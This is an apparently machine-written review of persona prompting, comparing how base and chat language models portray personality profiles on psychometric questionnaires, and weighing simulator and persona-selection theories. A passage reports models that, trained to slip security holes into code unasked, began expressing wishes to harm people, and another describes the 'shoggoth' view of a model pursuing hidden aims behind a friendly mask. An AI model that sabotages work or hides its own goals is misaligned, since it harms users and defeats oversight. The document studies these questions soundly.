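# Persona prompting and the range of personality profiles that base and chat language models can be made to show

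## Base models, chat models and personality tests

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and it can write in the voices of many different people. A persona prompt is text before a task that describes the speaker, who might be a patient nurse or a man who cheats his business partners. Since about 2022, researchers have used persona prompts to give models chosen personalities and have checked the results with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Most of these experiments use models that companies have trained to be helpful assistants, so it remains unclear whether this training makes some characters harder to produce and whether a model without it would show a wider range.

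### Two stages of training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed it books, news articles, code and forum conversations, and adjust it to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The model writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

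Pretraining rewards only good prediction, so a base model continues a document whether or not the continuation is useful to the person who typed the opening. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a well-known example. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 continued with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises. In the same example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, answered that people went to the moon.

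That further training is called post-training, and a model that has had it is called a chat model. In OpenAI's version, hired workers wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Some post-training now aims to shape personality directly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) defines character training as post-training meant to build traits, values and manner into the model itself, and describes it as largely unexplored in the public literature.

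A chat model still predicts tokens. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that the system places the user's request in a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. Post-training makes a knowledgeable, polite reply likely. The Assistant is a chat model's default character, but a base model can also play it, among many others, if the text sets it up. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt of fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, that got rudimentary assistance from a model with no post-training.

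The other characters come from the pretraining text. In one story that Marks and colleagues had a base model complete, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story requires some model of a selfish person's motives. On the simulator account, the language model produces all such characters but is not any of them. How many remain after post-training is an empirical question. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its post-training used less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities already present. That makes it less likely that post-training removes the characters on a large scale, though the figure may not hold for later models.

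### The traits and how questionnaires score them

The Big Five, the most widely used description of personality in psychology, places a person on continuous scales for five broad traits. The dark triad is a separate set of three socially aversive traits that overlap in callousness and manipulation. People high in Machiavellianism plan ahead and guard their reputations, those high in psychopathy act on impulse, and those high in narcissism mainly want their grand view of themselves confirmed. All three traits vary across the general population, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

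| Trait | A high scorer is | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | organized, reliable | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative | "Am the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | kind, forgiving | "Have a soft heart" |
| Neuroticism | anxious, touchy | "Get stressed out easily" |
| Machiavellianism | cynical, calculating | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" |
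| Narcissism | grandiose, entitled | "I know that I am special because everyone keeps telling me so" |
| Psychopathy | callous, impulsive | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |

The Big Five items here come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection that many language-model studies use. The dark-triad items come from the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which has 27 statements, nine for each trait. Both use a five-point scale, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" in the IPIP's sample questionnaire and from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" in the SD3.

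Some items are scored in reverse. For example, the IPIP statements for agreeableness include "Sympathize with others' feelings", "Take time out for others" and "Insult people". Agreeing with the last indicates low agreeableness, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. If a respondent answers 2, 1 and 4, the 4 becomes a 2, and the trait score is the average of 2, 1 and 2, or 1.67, which is very low. A more agreeable respondent who answers 5, 4 and 1 gets 5, 4 and 5, an average of 4.67.

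Reverse-scored items also expose a respondent who ignores the content. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that gives the same reply to every item will get contradictory scores within a single trait. If half the items are reversed and the reply is always 5, half the scores are fives and half are ones, with a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.00. The paper reports exactly these figures for the openness of BART, an early model without post-training. Without the standard deviation, the mean could be mistaken for a sign of an average personality.

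### Forms of persona prompt

A persona prompt's target profile is the set of trait levels it is meant to produce. Researchers have written persona prompts in several quite different ways. The five invented examples below all have the same target, a very disagreeable person.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | "Answer the questions as a very disagreeable person would." |
| Graded trait adjectives | "I'm extremely distrustful, extremely selfish, extremely unkind and extremely uncooperative." |
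| Role | "You are Ebenezer Scrooge, before the ghosts." |
| First-person life story | "I ran a garage for thirty years and never gave a discount, not even to family. My brother stopped phoning, which suited me fine." |
| Sample of talk | Ray told the new neighbours, "Your baby, your problem." When the office collected for a leaving gift, Ray said, "I never liked her." |

The bare instruction can also be numerical. One baseline method in *FATE-5* (2026) puts a target score from 0 to 100 for each trait in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message.

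Graded adjectives give finer control than a plain instruction. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) collected 104 trait adjectives, mostly from older research on how English words describe personality, and added qualifiers to make nine levels. For agreeableness, level 1 is "extremely" unkind, selfish and similar adjectives, level 4 is "a bit" unkind, level 5 is neither unkind nor kind, and level 9 is "extremely" kind. *Personality Vector* (2025) uses a shorter version of the scheme, with "very" for high intensity, "a bit" for low and no qualifier for the middle.

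A prompt can also give the model a character from its training text to play instead of a list of traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had the chat model Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters from films, books and other media. This method gives a large and varied set of profiles, but the experimenter cannot set each character's traits.

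The life story and the sample of talk are the natural choices for a model that only continues text. People really write documents that begin this way, and the likeliest continuation is more from the same speaker. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) present a life story as the answer to "Tell me about yourself" and put survey questions after it, so that the answers continue one person's account. A long story also implies details it doesn't state, such as the speaker's education or mood.

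A bare instruction works poorly with a base model because, as in the moon-landing example, the model may simply write more instructions. A role line that begins "You are" has the same weakness, but the opening of a scene with Scrooge in it would not. A list of adjectives falls in between. A base model could continue the list, which is in the first person, but Serapio-García and colleagues introduce it with an instruction to respond in a way that matches the description, and few real documents consist of seven adjectives and a questionnaire.

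Base and chat models respond best to different forms of prompt, which makes them hard to compare. If an experimenter gives both models the same instruction, the base model is at a disadvantage unrelated to the range of characters it can portray. If each model gets the form that suits it, differences in the results could come from the prompts as well as the training. A fair test would try several forms on both models.

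### Two ways of taking an answer

After giving the model a persona prompt and a questionnaire item, the experimenter can either compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers or let it write a response.

In the first method, the experimenter checks how likely the model is to produce "1", "2", "3", "4" or "5" as the next piece of text, and records the most likely digit. Serapio-García and colleagues did this directly with Google's PaLM models. For the other models, they used software that blocks every output except the listed options. They presented each item on its own, so no answer could influence a later one. The method always yields a number, which makes it useful for base models but can also mislead. If the five digits together have a probability of 2 percent, and the other 98 percent belongs to continuations that ignore the question, the method still records a digit,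 which may reflect little more than which numeral is common in such a position.

Letting the model write its answer is closer to how people use chat models, as Serapio-García and colleagues concede. But it adds noise, and base models produce a good deal of text that contains no answer. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) deals with the noise by repeating each item 27 times for six base models and their six chat versions, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is).

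### Range and rank order

One measure used in studies of induced personality is the inducible range, the distance between the lowest and highest trait scores that prompts can produce. Serapio-García and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the median score under prompts for the lowest trait level (level 1) from the median under prompts for the highest (level 9). On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible range is 4.

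The second quantity is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the level requested and the score observed. It replaces both sets of numbers with their ranks and correlates the ranks:

ρ = cov(R(X), R(Y)) / (σ<sub>R(X)</sub> σ<sub>R(Y)</sub>)

Here X is the requested level, Y the observed score, R the rank, cov the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A ρ of 1 means that every step up in the requested level brought a step up in the score, whatever the size of the steps. If nine requested levels produced scores of 2.90, 2.95, 3.00 and so on up to 3.30, ρ would be 1 even though the range was only 0.40.

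Serapio-García and colleagues prompted two sizes of the chat model Flan-PaLM for different levels of agreeableness, with 450 prompts each. Both models' scores followed the order of the requested levels about equally well, with a ρ of 0.92 for the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.94 for the version with 540 billion. But the small model's median score moved only from 2.37 to 4.12, a range of 1.75, while the large model's moved from 1.23 to 4.69, a range of 3.46. The small model never became very disagreeable. The range is therefore more informative than ρ about which characters a model can produce, and the two end points are better still, because a model may reach the top of a scale but not the bottom.

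Personas can span a wide range of personality profiles without being lifelike. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight chat models with 1,144 personas each. Every model with a ρ above 0.9 also exaggerated the differences between groups of personas. These groups differed by more than 6 standard deviations (effect size d), while natural differences between human groups reach about 2.

### What post-training might change

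Post-training could narrow the range of personality scores that persona prompts can produce, shift the score a model gets with no persona prompt, or do both. Invented agreeableness scores show how these cases differ.

| | Lowest prompted score | No persona | Highest prompted score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Chat model, shift only | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
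| Chat model, narrowing only | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Chat model, both | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

If only the default personality shifts, the chat model is nicer by default, but a prompt can still make it as nasty as the base model. If the range narrows, the prompts in the experiment can't produce the nastiest characters. A better prompt might still produce them, so the measured range is only a lower bound.

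There is some evidence that personality scores shift between base and chat models. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher than their base models on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. These runs used bland self-descriptions (a love of gardening, a favourite holiday) instead of a target profile. Moon and colleagues assert that instruction tuning narrows the range of personalities, suppressing many human traits and most human diversity. They also say that chat models give short, evasive answers when asked for a life story, but they base this on their own experience and report no measured range for either base or chat models.

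The obvious experiment is to run the nine levels on a base model and its chat version and compare the end points. Serapio-García and colleagues did not do this, because they only tried to shape models that answered the questionnaires consistently enough to score, and none of their base models did. The prompting experiments in *FATE-5*, *Personality Vector* and *The Chameleon's Limit* also used only chat models. The experiment would not settle the matter by itself, because random answers average about 3 whatever the prompt requests. A base model that cannot handle the questionnaire format would therefore show a range near zero, even if it could write a convincing villain in a story.

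## What simulator and persona theories predict

The main theories of where a language model's characters come from agree that the model learns many of them in pretraining. They disagree about what happens to the others after post-training makes one character, the Assistant, the default.

### The simulator account

The simulator account takes its name from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who compares a model trained only on prediction to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails, so a wrong answer is not a flaw in the laws. Likewise, a character in a model's text can be cruel or ignorant without the model being either. janus calls the model the simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra.

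Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token accurately, whether the text is a saint's diary or a swindler's letter. From this, janus concludes that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to the model's own limit. Following instructions is only one of the many patterns it can continue.

A base model should also be able to portray characters who do not appear in its training text. Writers can combine ordinary words into new descriptions, and a model that predicts language well has to handle such combinations. If the same holds for personality, a base model could portray a profile that is rare among real people, such as someone very anxious, very outgoing and very callous, as long as it has learned the individual traits.

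janus argues against picturing the model as an actor who wants to play its roles well. An agent that wanted to predict text would have reasons to make the text easier to predict, or to stop anyone from switching it off. Pretraining gives a model no such motive, because the model writes nothing during pretraining and so never earns a reward for the effects of its writing. This argument covers base models only. In reinforcement learning, a chat model does write whole answers and earns rewards for them.

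### How text picks out a speaker

A model can predict the next word better if it can infer who is probably writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them.

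When the network generated articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the data. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network had learned to distinguish the types of author without labels, and none of their opinions could be attributed to the network as a whole.

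Three authors with fixed lists of beliefs are much simpler than real people, but Andreas also reviews a more realistic case, a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and researchers could change the tone of the reviews the network wrote by setting that unit by hand. Both networks had only been trained to predict text, so the evidence applies to base models. However, Andreas warns that such experiments reveal only narrow slices of an author's state of mind.

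Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model does not settle on one speaker in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Its earlier answers had ruled some objects out, but it had never picked one.

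On this view, a short persona prompt leaves many possible speakers, and each new sentence rules out some of them. Experiments like that of Serapio-García and colleagues present every questionnaire item separately, so if the persona prompt is vague, a different speaker may in effect answer each item.

Users have sometimes coaxed chatbots into threats and abuse. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this shows only that the underlying base model can produce disagreeable characters, and that the model has no true voice beneath them. But their argument is about base models. They say it is unclear how post-training affects it, and suggest that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

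### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend these ideas to chat models. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training on an insult, for example, shifts probability toward characters who would say such a thing.

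Researchers trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Almost the same training did not have this effect when the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code. Persona theories explain both results, because a person who sabotages code unasked is plausibly malicious, while one who does it on request is only being cooperative. The results also suggest that models can still portray malicious characters after post-training, since a narrow set of examples was enough to bring one out.

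However, the explanation came after the results, and the theory could probably have explained the opposite outcome too. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the training might as easily have produced a sloppy but friendly Assistant. Marks and colleagues also cite a case where the opposite outcome would be harder to explain. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

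Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral machine for running characters, and any goals in its output belong to a character. Post-training may add simple extras, such as a filter on sexual content. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature behind a friendly mask, that has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them.

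The router view falls between these extremes. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character lies. Similarly, a model could play a villain until the conversation reached a sensitive topic, then switch to the Assistant.

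The character a model shows may itself be played by another character. An actor playing Hamlet could stay faithful to the part or could have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. Marks and colleagues use this analogy to ask whether some other character is playing the Assistant, but the question also arises when the Assistant plays someone else. A persona prompt written for a base model can specify a callous speaker directly, whereas one in a chat asks the Assistant to play that speaker, and the Assistant might soften the part. The model may also be simulating a whole story, whose plot may lead the Assistant to act in ways it doesn't intend.

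One experiment by Marks and colleagues compares a base model with its chat version. In a message written as if by a user, a coin flip decides whether the model gets a harmless dice problem (heads) or has to write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result. The chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favoured whichever outcome led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

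The coin flip is part of the user's message, where the Assistant isn't speaking, so the chat model is not simply a base model with one extra character. The model itself may have acquired preferences, as in the shoggoth view, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters, as in the operating-system view. Leakage alone would be enough to make a chat model's villains kinder than a base model's.

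### The mixture formula

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea of many possible speakers as a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, and c is the context, which is all the text so far, including any persona prompt. The speaker's state, z, covers personality, mood, beliefs and goals. The text rarely states z, so a reader has to guess it. p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker given the text, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that such a speaker would say u in that context. The integral averages p(u | c, z) over all possible speakers, weighting each by its probability.

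Strictly, the formula describes human writing. A base model learns to approximate it because the pretraining error is smallest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the text and on how close training gets to that minimum.

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training changes p(z | c), the distribution of the speaker's personality and goals z given the context c. They argue that because developers want a chat model to have one consistent voice, the speaker's personality becomes largely independent of the context, though the context can still change the speaker's goals. In their dialogue experiments, base models came closer than chat models to the variety of human replies. This is consistent with their argument, but the experiments did not measure personality traits.

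A less drastic possibility is that post-training only makes some speakers less probable. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a persona prompt contains a description that is 1,000 times more likely to come from a callous speaker than from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the description multiplies the odds that the speaker is callous by 1,000.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a callous speaker before the description | 2% | 0.01% |
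| The same as odds | 0.0204 | 0.0001 |
| Odds after the description | 20.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the description | about 95% | about 9% |

The same description therefore produces a callous speaker nearly every time in the base model but about one time in eleven in the chat model. The chat model can still produce this character reliably if the prompt says more. Adding a second, independent description that is equally strong raises the odds from 0.1 to 100 and the probability to 99%. If personality were completely independent of context, as in the extreme version of Kang and colleagues' claim, no amount of description would change the odds.

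In real prompts, two anecdotes about the same person are seldom independent evidence. A more serious problem is that a chat model's context fits both a callous person speaking and a helpful assistant who has been asked to play one. A longer description of the callous person fits both explanations equally well, so it does little to decide between them.

The results from chat models already rule out the extreme version in one sense, because persona prompts do change the models' answers. They moved the largest Flan-PaLM model's agreeableness across most of the scale. However, c appears in both terms of the formula, so a chat model could keep the Assistant's personality as z and still give Scrooge's answers because c contains a request for them. A questionnaire may not show whether z has changed or the Assistant is imitating Scrooge well.

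The two terms also separate two ways a role could come out too mild. *R²A* (2026), which uses a similar integral, calls the terms persona selection and persona realization. Selection fails if the persona prompt specifies a callous speaker but the model selects the Assistant or some milder person. Realization fails if the model selects the callous speaker but writes that speaker's lines badly.

### Two rival accounts

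Another theory is that post-training mainly teaches a model to follow instructions. A request to answer as a very disagreeable person is one such instruction, so a chat model should follow it better than a base model and show a wider range of personality profiles. This theory is consistent with the failures of base models on personality questionnaires.

It also has some support from *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which directly compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair a base model and its post-trained version. Every prompt had four worked examples, a short persona statement, a situation and a choice between answers A and B, a format that a base model can continue. Zhou and colleagues changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how much this changed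 the log odds of answer A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's).

After post-training, the average effect of an attribute was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the model pair. The effects generally kept their direction, but some shrank. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

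Persona prompts can have a larger effect in log odds without the model portraying a wider range of characters. Suppose a cautious persona picks a risky investment 50% of the time and a bold one 80%. If post-training doubles the effect in log odds and leaves the cautious persona at 50%, the bold one picks it 94% of the time. A model that had merely become more confident in all its answers would also show larger effects. In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that the post-trained model in each pair was always the more responsive one, but sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting for overconfidence removed most of that disadvantage. Their results count against the idea that post-training makes models unresponsive to persona prompts, but two-way choices cannot show how extreme a character either model can portray.

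The other rival account is that post-training builds a new agent, whose values limit every role it plays. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing, since networks trained this way have learned superhuman chess and Go without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues doubt that this is mainly what happens in today's chat models, because pretraining already supplies characters that have goals, and adapting one is simpler than building an agent from scratch. They add that much larger amounts of post-training could change this.

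Some of their observations, including the coin flip, fit the idea of a new agent fairly well. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it, and the model changed the subject every time. However, a rule against one kind of dangerous text could produce the same result, and it might not affect a character who is merely rude.

### Predictions for persona experiments

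None of these writers predicted the range of trait scores, so the entries in this table are inferences from their accounts. The first row is based on the strict version of the persona selection model, and the second is based on Kang and colleagues' account.

| What post-training does | Range compared with the base model | Effect of a longer persona prompt | How a softened villain appears |
|---|---|---|---|
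| Changes the odds of each character | Same end points, but some are harder to reach | Closes the gap | Some runs in character, others as the Assistant |
| Fixes one personality | Narrower on every trait | Small | The Assistant's manner in every run |
| Teaches instruction-following | Wider | Small once the request is clear | Little softening |
| Builds an agent with values | Narrower, mainly for harmful traits | Small where the role conflicts with the values | Every run moderate, or a refusal |

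A chat model's default profile does little to separate these accounts. They all predict the agreeable, calm profile that Serapio-García and colleagues found when no persona was requested. The simulator account, however, also predicts that a base model has no single default personality. Without a persona prompt, the base model should produce many different speakers across runs, each fairly consistent within a run. Tight clustering around one profile would count against the account. A wide spread would support it only if the individual runs are internally consistent, because random answering also produces spread.

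As the life story in a prompt grows longer, a base model's runs should also become more alike. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a huge number of people, so two runs may invent quite different people who both match it. On the first account in the table, a longer story should also move the chat model closer to the base model's profile, provided the text is really better evidence of a callous speaker than of an assistant playing one.

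The way a persona softens is probably the most informative result, but an average doesn't show it. Suppose a callous character scores 1.3 on agreeableness and the Assistant scores 4.2. If ten of twenty runs stay in character and ten revert to the Assistant, the mean is 2.75. Twenty runs that each portray a mildly unpleasant person could have the same mean. The median can mislead too, since it drops from 4.2 to 1.3 as the number of in-character runs rises from nine to eleven.

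Asking questionnaire items separately makes the problem worse. Suppose the callous speaker has a 60% probability and would answer 1, while the Assistant has a 40% probability and would answer 5. Recording only the most likely digit gives 1 every time, so the Assistant's answer never appears in the data. Sampling each item independently gives a mix of ones and fives with a mean of 2.6. To see consistent characters, an experimenter would have to keep the earlier answers in the context and examine the distribution of scores across many runs. Two clusters would suggest that the model sometimes selects the Assistant. A single moderate cluster would be harder to interpret, because the model might be selecting a mild character every time or playing a callous one mildly.

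Different results would count against each account:

- **Changed odds:** The chat model stays short of the base model's end points however strong the evidence for the character becomes, including sample lines in the character's own voice.
- **One fixed personality:** The chat model matches its base model at both ends of each trait in freely written text, and its characters vary as much from run to run.
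- **Instruction-following:** The base model, given stories or samples of talk that it can continue, goes further in both directions than the chat model does with clear instructions.
- **An agent with values:** The chat model plays callous characters as fully as the base model does, or it loses as much range on harmless traits, such as shyness, as on callousness.

A narrower range for harmful traits could result from a filter on harmful words, so it would not prove that post-training had created an agent. A task with selfish choices but no offensive language would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, if a model prompted to play a villain negotiated the price of a used car, a word filter would not affect its offers, but an agent that cares about fairness would still make them less selfish.

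The theories can also be compared using only the chat model. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. If post-training mostly changes the character who speaks in the Assistant's turn, a chat model that continues a plain story should show most of its base model's range. If the limits come from an agent or from traits that have spread to every character, villains in the story should stay mild too.

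## Whether personality questionnaires work on base models

A questionnaire can test these predictions only if the base model's answers depend on what the statements mean. Serapio-García and colleagues checked this on six base models and twelve chat models, and all six base models failed. Later studies suggest that the format was part of the reason. Some base models fill in a questionnaire quite sensibly if the prompt first shows how a particular person answered another one.

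### The test battery

Each model took two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-statement IPIP-NEO and the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI). It also took 11 scales measuring things that correlate with the five traits in people, including positive and negative emotion, four forms of aggression, and confidence in one's own creativity.

The statistics for judging a questionnaire require many varied respondents, but a model is only one system. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt, combining 50 bland self-descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the rating scale. They treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a separate respondent. With 419 items in the battery, this gave 523,750 answers per model.

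Reliability is the consistency of the items within one scale. The best-known measure, Cronbach's alpha, compares the variance of the separate items with the variance of their total:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ<sub>i</sub>² / σ<sub>x</sub>²)

Here k is the number of items, σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of item i across respondents and σ<sub>x</sub>² is the variance of the respondents' totals, all after reverse scoring. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate items and alpha approaches 1. Alpha is about 0 if the items are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. For a scale to pass, alpha and two related measures, Guttman's λ<sub>6</sub> and McDonald's ω, all had to reach 0.70. λ<sub>6</sub> reflects how well the other items predict each item, and ω reflects how far a single common factor accounts for all of them.

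A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, so the battery also tests validity. Convergent validity is the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, which had to average at least 0.60. Discriminant validity is how much stronger that correlation is than the correlations with other traits. Extraversion on the IPIP-NEO, for example, should correlate much more with extraversion on the BFI than with the other four BFI traits. The average difference had to be at least 0.40. Criterion validity requires the traits to relate to the 11 further scales as they do in people. For example, agreeable simulated respondents should score low on aggression, as agreeable people do.

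### Results for six matched pairs

The table compares the most reliable IPIP-NEO trait of each base model with the least reliable trait of its chat version. It also gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires.

| Model | Highest alpha, base | Lowest alpha, chat | Correlation, base | Correlation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
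| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The base PaLM model's alphas ranged from −0.55 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for agreeableness, while the reliability measures of its chat version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Larger chat models generally did better than smaller ones, but Llama 2's base model was as unreliable with 70 billion parameters as with 7 billion. Post-training was not always enough, since Mistral's chat version also failed.

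Alpha rises with the number of items, so a 60-item scale can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated. If all items have the same variance and an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had an alpha of 0.93 for conscientiousness, which implies an average correlation of about 0.18. The base model's alpha of 0.07 implies about 0.001. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) reports an alpha of only 0.30 for 272 Taiwanese students on a two-item agreeableness scale, which also implies a correlation of about 0.18. The gap between the base and chat models is therefore real, but the chat model's items correlate no more strongly than the students' two items.

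Because of these results, Serapio-García and colleagues left the base models out of their persona-prompt experiment, but they included Mistral's chat version despite its poor reliability. Its scores still followed the requested trait levels, with an average ρ of at least 0.80, though over an average range of only 0.78 points. A model can therefore fail the reliability test and still respond systematically to a persona prompt, so the base models' failure does not show that persona prompts would have had no effect on them.

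A near-zero alpha also doesn't show that base models lack consistent characters. You can't infer much about how anxious or callous someone is from their love of gardening. If a different speaker in effect answered each item, as the simulator account allows, alpha would be near zero even if each speaker had a definite personality.

### How an unread questionnaire produces a profile

A model that gives the same reply to every statement scores 3.0 if half the items are reverse-scored, as BART's openness score illustrated. If the model always answers 4, for example, half its answers count as 4 and the other half as 2.

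Many questionnaires reverse-score fewer than half of their items, so a model that answers every item the same way can still score higher on some traits than on others. The scoring key in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reverses 16 of the 44 BFI items, unevenly across the traits.

| BFI trait | Items | Reversed | Score if every answer is 2 | Score if every answer is 4 |
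|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10 | 2 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 9 | 4 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| Extraversion | 8 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 4 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| Neuroticism | 8 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

A model would seem rather open-minded if it tended to write "4" and closed-minded if it tended to write "2". The SD3 is more vulnerable to this bias, because it reverses only five of its 27 items, none of which measure Machiavellianism. Answering "4" to every item gives a score of 4.00 for Machiavellianism, 3.56 for psychopathy and 3.33 for narcissism, so a base model could look sinister merely because it favours the digit 4.

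PaLM's base model shows signs of this kind of answering. For each BFI trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical, which means at least half of the 1,250 simulated respondents got the same score. On the IPIP-NEO, λ<sub>6</sub> and ω were above 0.90 for every trait, even where alpha was negative. Flat answers could produce this combination if the prompt changed which digit the model repeated, for example from all fours to all fives. Each item would then predict the others perfectly, but the reverse-scored items would fall when the rest rose. Llama 2's base models had low values on all three measures, which looks more like noise.

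PaLM's base model passed one test of criterion validity, since its agreeableness scores fell as its aggression scores rose. But a tendency to choose higher digits could produce the same pattern, because it would raise scores on the aggression items and lower them on reverse-scored agreeableness items. The model's openness scores fell as its creativity scores rose, the opposite of the human pattern.

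Researchers can also create flat profiles when they clean up the data. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024), in *Personality at Scale*, found that chat models with fewer than 5 billion parameters often gave invalid answers. When one such model, Gemma 2B, replied "N/A", the researchers entered a "neutral" 2.5. A reader who sees only the averages can't distinguish such a model from one that plays a moderate person. Publishing the raw answers before reverse scoring, along with the number of invalid replies, would make the difference visible.

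### Trait shifts after post-training

*The Personality Illusion* compares six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their chat versions. The models took the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The chat models scored higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower on neuroticism.

To test the differences, the researchers ran a logistic regression that predicted from the trait scores whether a model was a base or a chat model. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism, with no reliable effect for extraversion or conscientiousness. These results support the direction of the shifts but don't give their size. The openness coefficient means that one extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is a chat model by e<sup>1.48</sup>, or about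 4.4, if the other scores stay the same. The paper misreads it as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two groups.

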